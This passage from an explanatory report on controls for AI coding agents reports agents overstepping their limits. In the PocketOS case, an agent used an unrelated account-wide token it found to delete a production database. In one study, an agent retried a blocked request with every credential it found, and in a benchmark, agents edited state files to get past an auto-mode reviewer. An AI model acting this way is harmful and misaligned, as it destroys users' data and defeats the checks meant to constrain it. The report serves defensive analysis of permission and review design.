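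Lemkin would probably have refused an approval prompt for `npm run db:push`, because he wanted no changes at all that day. But a prompt that showed only the command would not have told him which records were at risk, and a user approving dozens of routine commands might well have accepted it. The prompt would also have helped only if the harness had held the command until he answered, and the instruction in `replit.md` left it to the model to ask.

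### PocketOS and a token made for domain names

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Founder Jer Crane recounts the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

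For this it needed a Railway token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent put it into a direct request to Railway's programming interface (API), which in simplified form looked like this:

```
Authorization: Bearer [token]
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

The request does not identify the volume as production or indicate that the token was meant for domains. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

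Railway agrees with the central facts. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that "the request was authenticated, and our API honored it". The token had account-wide access, the broadest Railway grants. A person deleting the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted it immediately.

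The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies that were PocketOS's customers had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some recent customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system still billed them.

Applied to PocketOS, the six questions give a different pattern from Replit's. This reading is again an inference.

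- **Authentication** worked. The token was genuine, and Railway's API recognised it.
- **Capability exposure** gave no protection, because an agent that can run commands and read a token can reach an API without a dedicated tool for it. The shop's `web_request` tool left the same opening.
- **Guardrails** may or may not have run. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that can stop destructive commands, but neither account shows whether one examined this request.
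- **Authorization** allowed the deletion, since the token covered everything in the account. Crane had assumed that a token made for domains could change only domains.
- **Human review** did not take place. The API asked nobody for confirmation.
- **Idempotency** was irrelevant, because one request did all the damage.

The agent's instructions included a rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. The rule, as Crane quotes it, covers commands for git, a version-control program. In an explanation Crane reproduces, the agent rated deleting a database volume as far worse than the git commands the rule names. But a filter that enforced the rule literally would have let the request through.

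### Two disputes between PocketOS and Railway

Crane writes that every Railway token gives complete control. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

The narrower tokens restrict where a caller can act, while Crane also wanted to restrict which operations it can perform. Abdelwahab mentions fine-grained permissions only for OAuth, which Railway intends for outside applications. A token limited to staging would probably have stopped the deletion, but one limited to production might not have, and PocketOS might have needed a production token to manage its live service's domains.

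They also disagree about backups. Crane, writing about 30 hours after the deletion, believed that Railway had kept the backups in the same volume as the data and had lost both. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable and that Railway keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported a few days later. Crane's account is therefore out of date on whether the loss was permanent, but it is still good evidence of what a customer could find out at the time.

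### What would have stopped the PocketOS deletion

Railway's API would have rejected the deletion request if the token had permitted only changes to domains. The agent could still have found the token and sent the request.

Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API and delayed the deletion of backups as well. These changes would have let PocketOS restore its volume quickly, but the agent could still have taken the service down. Abdelwahab's claim that the problem can't happen again is true of immediate, permanent deletion, but the delay doesn't limit what an agent can reach with a token that covers a whole account.

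Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which gives agents a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens. Abdelwahab writes that an agent can't "go rogue" through it, but Crane objects that the server relies on the same permissions as the API. Even if Abdelwahab is right about the server, installing it wouldn't have removed the old token from PocketOS's files, so the agent could still have bypassed the server.

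Crane proposes that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. Typing the name wouldn't meet that condition, since an agent that can send a request can usually include a name. A text message could, provided the agent has no access to the phone. A more capable model might have been less likely to guess, but it would have found the same token with the same permissions, and PocketOS was already using what Crane calls the best model on the market.

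Both deletions drew attention because they were dramatic, so they are poor evidence of how often such failures happen. The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected do show that agents have made destructive mistakes elsewhere too. Asana's exposure of data across organisations belongs in the same table if the SANS editor was right about its cause, although it involved no runaway agent.

| Incident | Control trusted | Control missing |
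|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A freeze written as an instruction to the model | Authorization that kept the agent away from live data |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Authentication with a valid token | Authorization limited to the token's purpose |
| Asana, May–June 2025 | Authentication, with permission for the type of object | Authorization that checked which organisation owned the object |

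## Controls that fit two categories or none

Controls are harder to tell apart when one component does several of their jobs. Some coding agents now replace the human reviewer with a second model that approves or blocks the first model's actions. Like a guardrail, this model judges whether an action looks dangerous. It also handles authorization by deciding whether the user has permitted the action.

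### A model that approves in a person's place

Anthropic introduced such a reviewer for Claude Code, called auto mode, in March 2026. Auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). According to documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the reviewer blocks actions that exceed the task, affect unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to result from hostile content. It covers these separate criteria with a single decision.

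Anthropic describes roughly this procedure:

1. Reads, searches and edits to files in the project folder go ahead without review.
2. For most other actions, a fast first stage answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same input and makes the final decision.
4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

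The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's text so the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes tool results because they may contain injected instructions. So if the agent finds a job number in a query result and then cancels that job, the reviewer can't check where the number came from.

| Anthropic's test | First stage alone | Both stages |
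|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17 percent comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic calls such messages "approval-shaped evidence", and has not found a change to the reviewer's prompt that fixes the problem without drawbacks that outweigh the benefit.

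Auto mode does much better when the command itself is clearly dangerous. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89 percent of the planted commands in the experiment where paid testers blocked 13.6 percent.

The reviewer's reliance on the user's words can also be a weakness. In *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction to make it appeared in the user's own input. Allowing such calls is often right on a programmer's laptop, because the user owns the files. At the shop, a reviewer that worked this way would approve Tom's request for Lena's refund, because Tom did ask for it. Anthropic's exception is that the reviewer should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders, even on request.

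Limits that a user states in the chat are also less durable than rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in Kelly's *AI Agent Permissions*, the reviewer applies an instruction such as "don't push" but rereads it from the conversation at each check, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. A deny rule avoids this problem because Claude Code applies it before the reviewer runs, as Anthropic explains in its configuration guide.

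### When the request leaves out the limits

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. In one, the user writes "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", and the system also contains similarly named jobs that the agent must leave alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something:

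| Actions | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the reviewer checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

The simulated systems kept their lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited these lists directly, and auto mode doesn't review such edits. Auto mode does have this gap, but its size here depends on how the benchmark was built, so the middle row is the fairer measure of the reviewer's judgement. Auto mode also made little difference to the outcome. The agent safely completed 32.8 percent of tasks with it and 29.7 percent without any permission checks.

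Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81 percent with Anthropic's 17 percent, because AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden objects side by side. The answer key is also strict, since the agent may cancel only the user's own jobs even when a request says "the stale jobs" without the word "my". A human reviewer who didn't know that rule might have approved the same actions.

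### Consent screens

A consent screen records a human decision, but it belongs mainly with authorization. Suppose Lena connects her own shopping assistant to the shop through OAuth. On the consent screen, she clicks "Allow" to let the assistant request refunds on her orders. Unlike Marta's acceptance of a single refund, Lena's click gives the assistant a token it can use to request refunds she hasn't thought of yet.

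Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, distinguishes the two: "Approval is an event. Authorization is a state." When Lena clicks on a consent screen, her approval creates an authorization. If the assistant later returns a grinder she wanted to keep, a clearer consent page might not have helped, because nobody knew about that return when she clicked. She needs a narrower permission, a way to withdraw it, or a separate question before each refund.

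The "don't ask again" button in a coding agent works much the same way. By Anthropic's count, 62 percent of Claude Code users had either turned off permission prompts or clicked that button for shell commands. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of the resulting rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer.

### A model's own refusal

A model that declines to request an action is judging safety, as a guardrail does, but no separate component enforces its decision. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) distinguishes this restraint from enforcement. During 90 steps of coding work, a gate was set to block certain destructive requests. Agents attempted such requests in 5 steps, and the gate denied all of them. In one of those steps, the agent made seven attempts and tried every credential it had found, including an administrator's token from a backup file. In the other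 85 steps, the agents made no such requests, so the gate had nothing to block.

Refusals can also distort measurements of a reviewer. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced Claude Code's reviewing model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. Misses fell from 10 of 24 unauthorized actions to 1, which therefore doesn't necessarily show better judgement. In a separate set of 224 authorized actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134.

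### Replay protection and idempotency

In a replay attack, someone copies a valid message and sends it again. Replay protection and idempotency both involve recognising a repeated message. Replay protection rejects it because it may come from an attacker, whereas an idempotent service answers it without repeating its effect.

Lena's refund can use both. The harness adds a new random number and signature each time it sends the request, but keeps the key `case-2093`. The refund server can then reject an exact copy of an earlier message and still answer a genuine retry with the stored confirmation. If the server used one number for both purposes, it would have to either block the harness's retry or answer an attacker's copy.

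Replays and retries also need different fixes. If an attacker can replay messages, the shop needs fresher proof of who is sending them, which is part of authentication. If genuine retries cause second payments, the shop needs a key that stays the same across retries.

### Other ways to divide the controls

The four boundaries in the UT Austin slides separate a request's format from its meaning. A refund request for order 44710 may have the correct format even though no such order exists. In the shop's refund policy, the order's existence is just one of many conditions. Making this check a separate boundary helps a developer notice that the model invented an order number, a problem that changing the customer's permissions wouldn't fix.

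The same slides also divide controls by where they operate:

| Layer | What it controls | What it can miss in the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Harness permissions | When an interactive session stops to ask | A nightly script that calls the payment provider directly |
| Operating-system isolation | What running code can see and use | Whether the money goes to the right customer |
| Application authorization | Which effects outside the program may happen | A refund sent by a route that bypasses the check |

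The six-part list doesn't show these locations. A shop could tick "authorization" because the harness has permission rules, and overlook the script.

Surapani and colleagues use five layers: identity, delegation, enforcement, prompt injection and audit. The delegation layer covers authority that gets lost or grows as one agent hands work to another. The six-part list splits this problem between authentication and authorization.

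Prompt injection is an attack, though, so these five layers mix a cause of failure with types of control. This grouping helps in planning a defence, because stopping an injection may take a content filter, a permission check and a record of where each value came from. It helps less in deciding what a particular check has established.

### Isolation, audit, spending limits and undo

| Control | Question | In the refund example |
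|---|---|---|
| Isolation | What can running code reach? | A script the agent writes can't read the payment key |
| Audit record | What happened, and on whose authority? | An auditor can match the payment to Marta's approval |
| Spending limit | How much has gone out in total? | Refunds stop at 5,000 euros a day |
| Undo | Can someone reverse the effect? | The shop can cancel a payment it is still holding |

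Isolation can limit an action's reach without anyone judging the action. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode, which reviews only actions that need to leave a sandbox. In their illustration from internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside, and the reviewer approved all but 7 of the other 720. It caught 90.3 percent of invented cases in which an agent went too far, but Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. The reviewer never checks what an agent does to files inside the sandbox.

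A sandbox can also show a reviewer the effects of a command before they become permanent. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because users had explicitly asked for them. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote source code, and the other updated a database but also deleted three tables. Both effects appeared in a short report from a sandboxed run, and the agent found a safe way to finish each task after the command was blocked. The shop couldn't test a refund this way, because the payment provider is outside the sandbox and would send the money.

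An audit record can't stop the refund, but without one the shop may be unable to tell which control failed. Surapani and colleagues count it as an audit failure if nobody can trace an action back to a person, a policy and a decision.

A spending limit fits the existing list as an authorization rule, since the shop can add a running total to its refund policy. Isolation, audit and undo fit less easily, because a correct permission rule can't contain a malicious script, reconstruct yesterday's payments or restore a deleted database.

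### Whether the categories are arbitrary

Auto mode covers three of the six categories, so the lines between them may seem arbitrary. Treating identity and human review as inputs to authorization would shorten the list. One reason to keep a category separate is that its failure needs a different repair. Surapani and colleagues argue similarly for separating authentication, authorization and access control, because each "maps to a different failure mode".

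The best evidence for this reply comes from Yang and colleagues, who ran newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the AmPermBench requests. The reviewers approved between 54 and 93 percent of unauthorized actions. A stronger model didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code, as it should have if poor judgement were the main problem. In a separate comparison using nine models, more information about the objects involved didn't reduce the overall miss rate either.

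Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke limits that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files owned by Alex in the development environment. The reviewers judged those 132 actions, and the authorized ones, again:

| Product | Unauthorized actions approved, before and after | Authorized actions blocked, before and after |
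|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

This suggests that most of the misses came from absent authorization rules. But Yang and colleagues took the added limits from the answer key, so the limits were always complete and correct. Real users would have to write these limits themselves, and in Yan's experiment people mostly chose "ask" when they could have set a firm rule.

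The remaining errors needed different fixes. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a reviewer can't tell who owns the job even if it knows that ownership matters. In the nine-model comparison, when the limits were stated, adding tool results cut misses on such commands from 60 to 4 percent. Codex rates authorization and risk separately, and in one run it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized and medium risk. In nearly all of these cases, it mentioned in its explanation that the effect was small, limited or reversible. A more accurate risk rating wouldn't solve this, because the product has to treat missing permission as a reason to block.

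The repair test doesn't produce a single definitive list of controls. An expired approval and a changed amount need different repairs, but few people would put them under separate kinds of control. The test also gives reason to add isolation, audit and undo, so the six categories are not a complete list.

Another way to defend a set of categories is to take them from an established standard. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) vary how clearly an instruction identifies the action, the object and the setting, because a US government model of access control uses these attributes. Agents crossed at least one boundary in 56 to 68 percent of the runs in which they acted. The standard supports dividing an authorization decision into these parts, but it doesn't show whether human review or idempotency should be a separate category.

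A product such as auto mode therefore doesn't need to fit into one row of the table. It could record separate answers about danger, permission and consent, as Codex already partly does. An investigator could then see which answer was wrong.
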